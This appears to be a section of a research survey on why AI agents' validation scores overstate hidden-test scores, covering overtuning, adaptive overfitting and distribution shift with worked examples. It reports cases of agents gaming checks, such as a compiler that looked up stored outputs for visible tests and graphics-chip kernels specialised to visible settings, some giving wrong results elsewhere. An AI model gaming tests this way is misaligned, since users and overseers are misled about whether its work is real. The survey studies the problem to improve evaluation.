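On the exploitation view, the gap between visible and hidden scores comes from the agent's conduct more than from the search, but a search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep an exploit. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers, and could test them against a visible set of checks. In one run, with AIDE running the search, Codex first wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible checks and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version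 just looked up stored outputs for the visible checks, and it passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the later version because its visible score was higher.

That case was unusual, because Zhao and colleagues rarely found deliberate exploits when they read the programs. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but failed together. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, whereas Chen, Lau and colleagues found that stronger models exploited more often (rank correlation 0.77 after five rounds). Both findings can be true if most of the *SpecBench* gap comes from agents that couldn't build the whole system, while in the other study any agent that thought of cheating could do it. A large gap alone is therefore weak evidence of an exploit.

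Agents can also exploit the score without pressure from a user. Gallego found models specializing their programs unprompted while speeding up code for graphics chips, in a simple loop that kept each faster version. Of the 53 clear improvements on the visible settings, 16 didn't carry over to a hidden setting. Gallego traced 11 of these to code specialized for the visible settings, including two programs that gave wrong results elsewhere. Three more used a strategy that suited only the visible data, and in the other two the hidden setting had no room for improvement.

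In such a loop, an exploit, like a rare scoring bug, is more likely to determine the submission in a longer run. The number of attempts can therefore predict the gap even when exploitation causes it. Restricting what the agent can reach is a better test of exploitation than varying the length of the run, because it removes an exploit without changing the search. The Quran study came closest to this test with real user data, but it had three runs per agent and changed the instructions at the same time.

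## Number of attempts and size of the validation data

An agent that makes more attempts can have a larger score drop for several reasons, so a growing drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Three possible causes differ in how fast the drop should grow, whether more validation data should shrink it, and what should happen to the hidden-test score of the submitted candidate. In the table, n is the number of validation examples, and a defective candidate is one whose validation score is very high for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a scoring bug, a leak or an exploit.

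| Cause | Score drop with more attempts | Hidden-test score with more attempts | Effect of more validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing among noisy scores | Grows slowly | Rises ever more slowly, or stays flat | Drop shrinks like 1/√n |
| Adaptive overfitting | Can grow faster | Can stall or fall | Drop shrinks, but more attempts can restore it |
| A few defective candidates | Jumps when the first one appears | Falls | Almost none |

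### Overtuning in ordinary hyperparameter search

Automated hyperparameter search tunes the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, by trying up to several hundred combinations, scoring each on validation data and keeping the best. It works much like an agent's search, but it involves no language model that could cheat or write faulty scoring code. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer measured how often the search ends with a combination that does worse on new data than one it had chosen earlier.

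Let c_t be the candidate with the best validation score after t attempts, and let test(c) be the hidden-test error of candidate c, so lower is better. Overtuning after t attempts is

test(c_t) − min over s ≤ t of test(c_s).

Overtuning is how much hidden-test performance the searcher would have gained by stopping at the best earlier point. Selection loss instead compares the final choice with every candidate, including those that never led on validation. Suppose an agent tries five candidates with validation accuracies of 81.0, 83.5, 84.0, 86.0 and 85.0. Each of the first four takes the lead in turn, and their hidden-test accuracies are 79.5, 80.0, 82.0 and 81.5. The agent chooses the fourth, so overtuning is 82.0 − 81.5 = 0.5 points. If the fifth candidate had a hidden-test accuracy of 84.0, selection loss would be 2.5 points, but overtuning would still be 0.5 because the fifth never led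 on validation.

Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest improvement that any leader achieved over the first candidate. In the example it is 0.5 / (82.0 − 79.5), or 20%. A value above 100% means the search ended with a candidate worse than the first one.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer computed relative overtuning for seven published collections of tuning runs. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which no leading configuration improved the test result by more than 0.001. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, and about 10% ended worse than the default or first configuration. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of runs lost all their progress.

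The researchers acknowledge that the relative measure behind the 10% figure can overstate the problem. A run that gains 0.002 and then loses 0.003 counts as severe, although nobody would notice the difference in practice. The test scores are also noisy, so some earlier leaders that scored better on the test were only lucky. Still, some loss of progress is normal even in a search with no agent, and it is a useful baseline for judging the gaps that agents produce.

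### More attempts

The number of attempts has a modest effect in this data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer looked most closely at 14,400 runs in which a program tried 500 random settings on small yes-or-no classification tasks. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the odds that a run had overtuned are about 1.7 times as high after 500 attempts as after 50, and that they level off at around 380 attempts. The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference. The odds were five times as high with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as with a simple linear model.

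The effect levels off because overtuning can change only when a new candidate takes the lead, which happens less often as attempts accumulate. If a program draws its candidates at random, the k-th one has a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of leaders after k attempts is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. That is 4.5 after 50 attempts and only 6.8 after 500. Bertran and colleagues' agents likewise made only four to eight improvements per run.

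Bayesian optimization uses earlier validation scores to decide which settings to try next, and random search doesn't, so comparing them tests for adaptive overfitting. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer compared random search with two Bayesian optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 attempts. The optimizers raised the odds of some overtuning by 9% and 21%, but when overtuning occurred it was about a quarter smaller than with random search. On balance, adapting to the scores helped slightly. HEBO's final choice had a selection loss 0.2 points lower than random search's, and SMAC3's was about the same as random search's.

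Earlier studies that the paper reviews disagree about whether more attempts widen the score drop. Fabris and Freitas (2019) ran an automated tuning system on 17 datasets and found no significant correlation. Schröder and colleagues (2025) used 64 datasets and found that the part of the drop caused by the optimizer's adaptation grew with the number of attempts. They also found that larger validation sets shrink the part caused by choosing the final winner, but that the part caused by adaptation can persist.

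Agents make far fewer attempts when each one is a long training run. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZERO*, describe a system from Amazon in which a language model manages the reinforcement learning of a smaller one. It reads the training curves, changes several settings at once and resumes training from a saved checkpoint, for up to 16 rounds. In one set of experiments, the small model learned to answer music-theory questions, with 200 questions for validation and 200 for the hidden test:

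| | Validation (%) | Hidden test (%) | Score drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no search | 52.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Search run by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.0 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Search run by Claude Opus 4.8, shown only the reward | 56.0 | 49.5 | 6.5 |
| Search run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 55.5 | 7.0 |
| Search run by Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 12.0 |

The drop was already 8 points without any search, so most of it can't come from the 16 rounds. The same model's scores on two random sets of 200 questions would often differ by 5 points, which is enough to explain much of the variation in the last column. The validation scores were all several points too high, but they put the five set-ups in the same order as the hidden-test scores, so they would have been enough to choose the best one.

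Fang and colleagues also ran the system on four larger tasks, using a bigger model and 500 validation and 500 test questions per task. On three of them, the hidden-test score rose at every stage of the best training strategy. The exception was WildSci, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the second stage, the system doubled the learning rate, and the model began to drift too far from its starting point. In the third stage, it tightened the limits on that drift, and the model's answers lost nearly all their variety, a failure called entropy collapse. During the collapse, the validation score rose slightly while the hidden-test score fell.

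In the fourth stage the system loosened the limits again, and the hidden-test score recovered to slightly below its level after the second stage. The validation score kept rising, and the final scores were 64.0% on validation and 58.5% on the hidden test. This is overtuning by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer's definition, because an earlier leader scored higher on the hidden test. They found some overtuning in about 40% of the tuning runs they counted, so one case in four tasks isn't unusual. A warning sign was visible in the training records but not in the validation score. The entropy of the model's outputs had fallen to about 0.2, while a healthy level is 0.7 to 0.8. Fang and colleagues recommend watching such signals as well as the score.

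### More validation data, and what counts as an example

More data helped more reliably than fewer attempts did. The 14,400 tuning runs used datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and the design was balanced, so the fitted effects in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* give an average for each size. These averages pool three metrics (accuracy, log loss and a ranking measure called ROC AUC):

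| Examples in the dataset | Score drop after 500 attempts | Selection loss after 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Ten times as much data reduces sampling error by a factor of 3.2. The selection loss shrank by a similar factor, 2.9, and the score drop shrank by a factor of 5. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times, instead of holding out a single fifth of the data, also cut the score drop by 2.8 points and the selection loss by 0.7 points.

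They also tested drawing a new validation split for every candidate, which bears on the lucky splits that Hambardzumyan and colleagues blamed for part of the trouble with self-scoring agents. With a single held-out fifth of the data and ROC AUC as the metric, new splits raised the score drop by 5.5 points but lowered the selection loss by 0.6. The selection loss may have fallen because a fixed split lets the same unrepresentative examples mislead the whole search. Across all settings, new splits made overtuning slightly more common, so changing the split looks like a mild problem at worst.

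The number of rows in a dataset can greatly overstate how much validation data there is. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to make it cheaper to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. They predicted a new model's score on a full benchmark from its results on a small subset of the tasks, and had a coding agent search for better ways to choose the subset and make the prediction.

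An agent wrote methods that pick 32 of 107 tasks and use them to predict a model's score on all 107. It had the results of six models. To score a method, the researchers fitted it on five models, predicted the full score of the sixth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The agent saw the average error (the validation error) and revised its method. A seventh model's results stayed hidden from it. Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 points, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

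The validation data amount to 642 results, but for this purpose there are only six data points. The question is how well a method predicts the score of a model it hasn't seen, and each method gets one test of that per model. If the errors vary from model to model with a standard deviation of σ_m, and from task to task with a standard deviation of σ_t, then the average over M models and T tasks has a variance of about

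σ_m² / M + σ_t² / (M × T).

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. If σ_m is 3 points, the standard error with six models is at least 1.2 points however many tasks are added, because extra tasks give more detail about the same six models but no information about how a seventh would differ.

Extra tasks also make overfitting easier, because there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, and a method needs to get only six predictions right. Leaving one model out limited what each method could fit, but the agent could still study all six models' results and build what it learned into the next method.

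Choosing the luckiest of the 34 methods can't explain a validation error of 0.01. If the methods had been unrelated and about as good as the first, the luckiest would have had an error of roughly 1 point. The agent must have fitted its methods to the six validation models, which makes this one of the clearest cases of adaptive overfitting in an agent's search. The overfitting did little visible harm, however, since the error on the hidden seventh model hardly changed. With only one hidden model, it is hard to tell whether the methods got slightly better, got slightly worse or stayed the same.

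The shortage of models also affects the subsets that Aggarwal and colleagues recommend, which they chose with a simpler method and no agent. On an older benchmark with results from nine models, a subset of 50 tasks predicted a left-out model's score with an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for random subsets balanced by difficulty. The error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. They chose 50 because it preserved the ranking of the models, not for its low error, but the results for 49 and 51 tasks suggest that the error for a new model would be nearer 4 points than 2.

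Small task counts cause similar trouble when the hidden test is small too. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, built an agent called Arbor that records its ideas, experiments and lessons in a tree. They compared it with Codex and Claude Code on six research tasks. One was to improve the harness of an agent that does command-line work, with 36 visible tasks and 53 hidden ones. Converted from percentages, the results were:

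| Harness | Visible tasks solved (of 36) | Hidden tasks solved (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 21 | 37 |
| After Codex | 23 | 39 |
| After Claude Code | 27 | 38 |
| After Arbor | 26 | 41 |

Jin and colleagues interpret Claude Code's result as overfitting because its version solved six more visible tasks than the starting version but only one more hidden task. They may be right, but the number of hidden tasks solved would vary by about three from chance alone. The drop from visible to hidden score is misleading here because the hidden tasks were easier to begin with, so gains over the starting version are a better measure. Across the 18 combinations of six research tasks and three agents, the gain was smaller on the hidden data than on the visible data in nine cases, larger in eight and equal in one, which is about what one would expect if there were no general overfitting.

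Arbor's hidden test isn't fully hidden, because Arbor checks that a change improves the test score before adopting it. This check can inflate the final score. Across the six tasks, 61 of Arbor's 249 experiments beat the starting point on the visible data, and it adopted 25. On the command-line task, Arbor solved four more tasks than the starting version. If seven equally good harnesses had gone through the check on that task, the luckiest would have solved 4 or 5 more hidden tasks than its true ability warranted with unrelated errors, and about 1.4 more with errors correlated at 0.9.

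### A few defective candidates

More attempts can also lower the hidden-test score when no candidate builds on another. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had agents write programs to find motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins recognize. The validation score came from 15 synthetic cases, and the hidden benchmark covered 53 proteins with real DNA. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a program ranks a true binding site above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

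Smith collected two pools of one-shot programs, each program written by a fresh agent that never saw a score. One pool had 114 programs from agents given a long prompt that took them through the steps of the scientific method, and the other had 88 programs from agents given a much simpler prompt. Smith then drew a set number of programs at random from a pool and recorded the hidden score of the one with the highest validation score, repeating this 5,000 times for each number of draws. As the number of draws increased, the hidden score of the selected program rose and then leveled off in the pool of 88, but fell in the pool of 114.

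One program turned the rising curve into a falling one, even without feedback or iteration. It had the best validation score in the pool of 114, at about 0.87, but did badly on the hidden benchmark. It is selected whenever it is in the sample, which happens about one time in eight with samples of 15 and always with the full pool.

The pool of 88 might have behaved the same way if Smith hadn't cleaned it. A temporary data leak let two later runs read the study's leaderboard and submit copies of another run's winning program. Smith deleted those two runs and all others from the same period, 36 in total. The copied program came from the run with the highest validation score in the study, 1.02. (An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the validation score must include something else, probably a bonus for speed.) That run's late version scored 0.70 on the hidden benchmark. If the copies were of that version,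 they would have been selected whenever they were in the sample, which would have lowered the second curve too.

Iteration seems to produce more programs of this kind. In the run that reached 1.02, the hidden score went from 0.82 to 0.84 and then to 0.70 as the agent kept optimizing. Other search systems that Smith ran on the same task ended with programs that scored about 1.0 on validation, but on the hidden benchmark these scored 0.58 to 0.60 or found no motifs. Programs from the middle of the same runs did well. The hidden benchmark uses real DNA instead of synthetic cases, so some of the low-scoring programs may have solved the synthetic cases legitimately and still done poorly on real DNA.

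The best iterating agents had a prompt containing little more than the problem and the last attempt. Over ten runs of 15 attempts, their top validation score averaged 0.891, compared with an expected 0.846 for the best of 15 one-shot programs. On the hidden benchmark, their best program scored 0.874 and the best one-shot program scored 0.876. That one-shot program had a validation score of only 0.802, so selection by validation score would not have picked it. Smith concludes that agents on this task mostly sample what the model already knows, and that feedback adds little.

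An invented calculation shows how strongly a few defective candidates can affect a search. Suppose the true accuracies of independent candidates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the agent submits the one with the best validation score. Suppose also that 1% of candidates are defective, beat all the others on validation and have a true accuracy of 60%. The expected hidden-test accuracy (%) of the submission is then:

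| Candidates tried | No defects, 1,000 validation examples | 1% defective, 1,000 validation examples | 1% defective, 10,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| 50 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| 100 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

If no candidates are defective, each additional attempt raises the expected accuracy, but by less each time. If 1% are defective, the expected accuracy peaks after about seven attempts and then falls, while the best validation score keeps rising, much as in Toledo and colleagues' 90-hour runs. Using ten times as much validation data recovers at most 0.3 points, because a bug in the scoring code produces the same error on 10,000 examples as on 1,000.

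Luck and adaptive overfitting should produce a small gap in most runs, while defects should produce a large gap in a few runs and leave most unaffected. Averages don't show this difference. A researcher with 20 runs of the same agent can check which pattern they fit, and can rescore the top few candidates from each run with separately written code. Few of the studies report individual runs in enough detail for an outsider to do this.

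## Hidden evaluations that differ in kind from the visible one

A hidden test can consist of more examples from the source that supplied the validation data. It can also demand something new, such as predictions outside the range the model has met, for another hospital's patients or after a longer training run. A researcher who has both sorts of hidden data can split the score drop in two, a simpler version of Recht and colleagues' split into three parts:

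validation − new-kind hidden = (validation − same-source hidden) + (same-source hidden − new-kind hidden).

The first bracket includes the effects of luck and adaptive overfitting, and it shrinks as the validation set grows. The second bracket can be large even after a single attempt with unlimited validation data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, reports the scores needed to compute both brackets. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on test examples from the same datasets, and 0.912 on whole datasets it had not trained on. The first bracket is therefore −0.001 and the second is 0.085. No agent took part, so a change of data source can produce a gap of this size without any long search.

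Same-source gaps were also small for Bertran and colleagues' agents, at 0.0 to 1.9 points on five classification tasks. Few studies of agents measure both types of gap, but several use a hidden evaluation that clearly differs in kind from the visible one.

### New ranges, periods and populations

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether an agent that keeps its files and conversation from earlier tasks does better than one that starts fresh. They gave five agents series of related tasks from nine families, with 30 minutes per task. The agents saw only development (validation) scores and chose one of their submissions as final. The researchers then scored every submission on hidden data.

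In one family, the agent must find a formula that fits noisy measurements, with 384 training and 384 development examples. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect formula, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The visible inputs lie within 1.5 of a center. The hidden score averages the R² on 2,000 points from that range and 2,000 points further out, up to 3.5 or 4.5 from the center depending on the task.

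One agent, Kimi K3, found a good formula within minutes and then replaced it:

| | Development R² | Hidden R² |
|---|---|---|
| Early formula, after 7.3 minutes | 0.961 | 0.593 |
| Submitted formula | 0.99979 | −1.354 |

The hidden score averages the scores on two ranges, so the score on each can be estimated. If each formula did as well on new points from the visible range as on the development data, the early formula had an R² of about 0.2 on the distant points and the submitted one about −3.7. The whole drop would then come from the distant points.

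The early formula was built around the sine of a product of two inputs, which matches only one of the study's five equation templates. The rest of that equation is the cosine of a distance r. The agent improved its development score by adding quadratic terms, among others, and the likely reason for the gap is that a quadratic resembles a cosine only near the center. At r = 1.5 the cosine is 0.07 and the parabola 1 − r²/2 is −0.13, but at r = 4.5 they are −0.21 and −9.1. Quadratic terms can therefore fit the visible range almost perfectly and fail badly outside it. More validation examples from the same range would not have exposed the problem.

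A forecasting run went wrong in a similar way. After 4.5 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol had a model with an error of 0.453 on the development data and 0.545 on the hidden data, which cover a later period. It then kept adjusting the weights of its ensemble, and each accepted change lowered the development error. The model it submitted had an error of 0.417 on the development data and 1.049 on the hidden data. An agent that started fresh ended at 0.523. Overfitting to the development period could explain part of the increase in hidden error, in addition to the change of period.

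Qin and colleagues picked these runs to illustrate failures, and the averages are much less extreme. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best candidate from agents with memory scored 24.0 points higher on the hidden data than the best from agents without it after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points higher at the deadline. Memory changed the final submission's score by less than a point on average for four of the five agents, and raised it by 7.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Selection loss differed between the two set-ups by −0.7 to +1.3 points, depending on the agent.

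The results by task family roughly show where final scores are unstable. In the three synthetic families, whose hidden rows come from the same generator as the visible ones, memory changed an agent's average final score by at most 5.0 points in either direction. The changes ranged from −10.9 to +41.2 points in the formula family and from −6.6 to +18.5 in energy forecasting. They stayed under 3 points in the other two forecasting families, where the hidden data also come from a later period, so a later test period doesn't always make final scores unstable.

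The same unevenness appears in medicine. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, had four agents build prediction models from patient records and tested some of the models on patients from another cohort, hospital or period. The agents kept about 100% of their score on two such tasks and 85–99% on a third, but only 34–67% on the tasks that involve predicting sepsis. The agents built a separate model for each setting, so these percentages compare different models.

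A hidden evaluation can also use a different measure from the visible one. In Zhou and colleagues' classification tasks, the agents mostly aimed for a high AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. Doctors also need calibrated risks, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the event. Across all 15 tasks, two of the agents beat simple baseline models on the main score, but their calibration errors were about three times the baselines' (0.086 and 0.075, against 0.027). The agents could produce calibrated models when the task description asked for them. When the researchers added calibration to the stated goal of a diabetes task, the average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 and the AUROC stayed about the same (0.676 before, 0.683 after).

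### New configurations

In Gallego's study of kernels, or graphics-chip programs, 16 of 53 agent-written speed-ups (about 30%) failed on held-out configurations. Gallego tested three models on 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks, with one run for each completed pairing of task and model. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model rewrote the current kernel, and a program checked and timed it on about three visible configurations, such as different problem sizes. One hidden configuration, with a new size, new parameters or differently distributed data, was used only after the search.

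Gallego counted a run as an improvement if the final kernel was at least 5% faster on the visible configurations. Timings of compute-heavy kernels repeated to within 1%, so lucky measurements can't explain much of the gap. The table gives one example for each cause of failure that Gallego identified:

| Cause of the failure | Cases | Example: visible speed | Same kernel: hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|
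| Gaming: fast code for the visible settings, neglected code for others | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Gaming: wrong results on code that the visible settings never run | 2 | 36.5× | wrong results |
| Overfitting: a method that suits the visible sizes or data | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Harmless: no room for improvement in the hidden setting | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

(Speeds are relative to the starting kernel.)

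In the first example, every visible configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that degree, but the hidden configuration used degree 3. In the overfitting example, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a method that works well on evenly spread data, but the hidden data were heavily skewed.

Most of the failures did little damage. Twelve of the 16 kernels ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times their original speed, so the user lost the promised speedup and at most 12% of the original speed. Of the other four, two gave wrong results and two ran at 0.34 and 0.23 times the original speed.

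Overfitting is hard to distinguish from harmless failure. A language model assigned the causes, and a second grader, without seeing the model's verdicts, agreed on 15 of 21 kernels. The second grader attributed two of the three cases the model had called overfitting to noise. The two graders agreed on whether a kernel was gamed or harmless for 18 of the 21.

Hidden configurations are useful only if the agent can't guess them. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and four winning kernels contained code written for it and passed the hidden test. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four cases of such code disappeared without it. Most kernels still passed, but one ran at 0.68 times the original speed on the hidden setting, compared with 2.31 times when the model knew about the setting. Problem sizes that were not powers of two made a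 better test, because the models had tuned their code for powers of two.

A rerun of the degree-2 task with fresh sampling gave almost the same hidden loss through a different trick. Another of the three reruns reproduced none of its original gain. The set-up may therefore predict the kind of failure better than it predicts the code.

### New tasks

Some systems optimize a general tool, such as an agent's instructions, which people will use on tasks that the search never included. In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), one agent adjusts the optimizer while a neural network trains, and another rewrites the first agent's instructions and code library between runs. The feedback came from three training tasks. The score is the number of standard deviations by which a result beats the usual training recipe.

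With Claude Opus 5.5 as the first agent, the score on new random seeds of the three training tasks rose from 10.48 to 11.49, 13.91 and 14.33 over successive generations of rewriting, so the gain was not luck with particular seeds. On three unseen machine learning tasks, the score rose from 8.71 to 9.75 after the first generation, then fell to 7.51 and ended at 8.23. Early rewrites mostly added general advice, such as choosing the first change carefully, while later ones increasingly recorded recipes for the training tasks. One such recipe from the library, applied unedited, scored 9.71 on the training tasks and −21.80 on the unseen ones.

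The decline is less certain than it looks. The final version scored 0.48 lower than the starting one on unseen tasks, entirely because it lost 1.1 accuracy points on one task. Normal variation on that task is so small that 1.1 points count as 3.2 standard deviations. The final version also helped two other models on the unseen tasks, raising GPT-5.5 from 1.18 to 6.54 and GPT-6.1 from −0.01 to 6.87.

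Selecting on more varied tasks seems to help. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite a research agent's code 99 times and kept a rewrite only if it improved the average hidden-test score over three families of tasks. The seven accepted rewrites raised this score from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent also beat the original on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. On the weather benchmark and one other, the version accepted at step 47 beat the final one from step 85. This is a mild form of the early peak in Lu and colleagues' results.

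An average over new benchmarks can hide how uneven the transfer is. In Xu (2026), *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly rewrote its own harness using tasks from five benchmarks. It gained about 5 points on unseen tasks from those benchmarks and an average of about 12.5 points on five other benchmarks. Nearly all of the 12.5 came from one benchmark, where the score must have risen by roughly 60 points, while scores on the other four changed little.

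### Short training as a stand-in for long training

An agent without enough compute to train every candidate fully may train each one briefly and keep those that score best. The final result is then hidden in the sense that it comes from a longer run. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) measured how well the short score predicts the long one. The candidates were programs that transform training images, for example by cropping or recoloring them. Each search kept its ten best candidates after one epoch (one pass through the training data), and these were then retrained for 20 epochs.

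| Dataset and network | Rank correlation, 1 epoch with 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | 0.756 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.470 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.024 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | −0.024 | −0.32 to 0.28 |

The one-epoch score reliably measures how fast a network learns at the start, not how good it ends up. Across 6,000 candidates on CIFAR-10, the one-epoch scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.853, so the score isn't simply noisy. Untransformed images, for example, gave 58.3% after one epoch against 46.7% for a standard random-transformation policy, but after 20 epochs the policy was ahead by 80.4% to 76.6%. More validation images would not have corrected the one-epoch ranking.

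Five searches competed, and four of them used language models. The fifth, which Shrestha and colleagues call brute force, drew random combinations from a fixed menu of transformations. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet network, the best accuracies were:

| Search | Language model | Candidates | After 1 epoch (%) | After 20 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No | 6,000 | 61.24 | 81.15 |
| OlympicCoder-7B | Yes | 10 | 47.08 | 87.28 |
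| OlympicCoder-7B, fine-tuned | Yes | 270 | 59.03 | 86.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Yes | 10 | 51.41 | 81.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | Yes | 270 | 59.70 | 88.77 |

Brute force had the best score after one epoch and the worst after 20, and its ten retrained candidates had the lowest average of any search. On SVHN, where the correlation was 0.756, it ranked in the middle on both measures. On CIFAR-100, however, where the correlation was also near zero, the best brute-force candidate (50.3%) beat both fine-tuned models (48.7% and 49.1%).

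Shrestha and colleagues argue that picking the top of thousands of candidates favors those whose short scores are too high. This can't be the full explanation if the correlation is really zero, because the top ten of 6,000 would be no better or worse than ten random ones. Brute force could do worst only if the correlation within its own pool was negative or if the language models proposed better candidates. Retraining a random sample of the 6,000 would show which was true, but the researchers didn't do this, and they used only one random seed.

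Fine-tuning on the one-epoch score gives cleaner evidence. The researchers trained the language models on pairs of programs in which the second had the higher one-epoch accuracy. On CIFAR-100, this raised Qwen's best one-epoch result from 16.5% to 24.6% but lowered its best 20-epoch result from 58.3% to 49.1%. On SVHN, where the one-epoch score is informative, both results improved. Ten epochs may be a good compromise, since the correlation between 10-epoch and final accuracy was 0.84 to 0.92 on the three datasets. Those correlations are optimistic because both accuracies come from the same training run.

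### Correlation as a predictor

Whether selection works depends on how well the visible score orders the candidates by their hidden score. Suppose both scores are roughly normally distributed across k independent candidates, with correlation ρ, and the hidden scores have a standard deviation of s. The candidate with the best visible score then beats the average candidate on the hidden test by an expected

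ρ × s × E_k,

where E_k is the expected highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution (2.25 for 50 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000). Oracle selection gains s × E_k, so the selection loss is (1 − ρ) × s × E_k. In Hu and Tang's model, ρ is the square root of h², the real share of the winner's measured advantage.

If the candidates' hidden accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected hidden accuracy of the chosen candidate is:

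| Correlation | Best of 50 (%) | Best of 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oracle selection) | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| 0.9 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| 0.75 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| 0.5 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| 0.25 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| −0.25 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

When visible and hidden scores have a correlation of 0.9, going from 50 to 1,000 attempts raises the hidden score by 2.7 points. The gain falls to 0.7 points at a correlation of 0.25 and disappears at zero. If the correlation is negative, the extra attempts lower the hidden score.

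The relevant correlation is the one among the candidates being compared. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language model that scored chatbot answers, using 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection. The formula predicts 27%, and coarse scores that often tied probably explain some of the difference.

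Agents face this problem late in a search, when most of the leading candidates are close variants. If errors on 1,000 validation examples are independent, the correlation is 0.92 when the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, but only 0.37 when the standard deviation is 0.5 points. A high correlation over the whole run therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation among the candidates for the final choice.

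A low correlation causes little loss if the candidates are nearly equal, since the loss also depends on s. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes a search over agent harnesses that estimates each candidate's score from part of the validation set. With 20% of the samples, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the full scores, and the top pick was 12th best of 60 by full score, at 51.3% against 54.7% for the best. With 7%, the correlation was only 0.13, but the top pick was 10th best, at 46.4% against 47.8%. The second pick was also lucky, and one choice from 60 is little evidence about a method.

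Measuring ρ requires scoring more than a handful of candidates with the new kind of evaluation. Even with the 41 to 43 candidates per setting that Shrestha and colleagues retrained, the intervals around the low correlations extended about 0.3 on either side. Those candidates also have to be separate from any final test, or the test becomes part of the search.

Scores can drop a lot even when validation and hidden-test scores are highly correlated. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set lowered accuracies a lot but hardly changed the order of the models. The candidate with the best validation score can also do badly on the hidden test despite a high correlation. If one of 100 candidates ranks first on validation and last on the hidden test, the rank correlation falls by only about 0.06, but a search that submits the candidate with the highest validation score will submit that one.

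## Automated alignment research: from the tuned benchmark to new data and models

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. They usually measure progress indirectly, for example by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses on a benchmark. An agent can raise such a score quickly, but the gain matters only if it carries over to other situations and models. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic twice let Claude agents optimize such a measure for days, then tested the results on data or models that the agents hadn't optimized for.

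### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In April, Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, whose answers they would often misjudge. The researchers imitated this by having a small language model (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, half a billion parameters) teach a larger one (Qwen3-4B-Base, 4 billion). The student learns from the teacher's labels, many of which are wrong. In the main task, a model must pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

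The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy),

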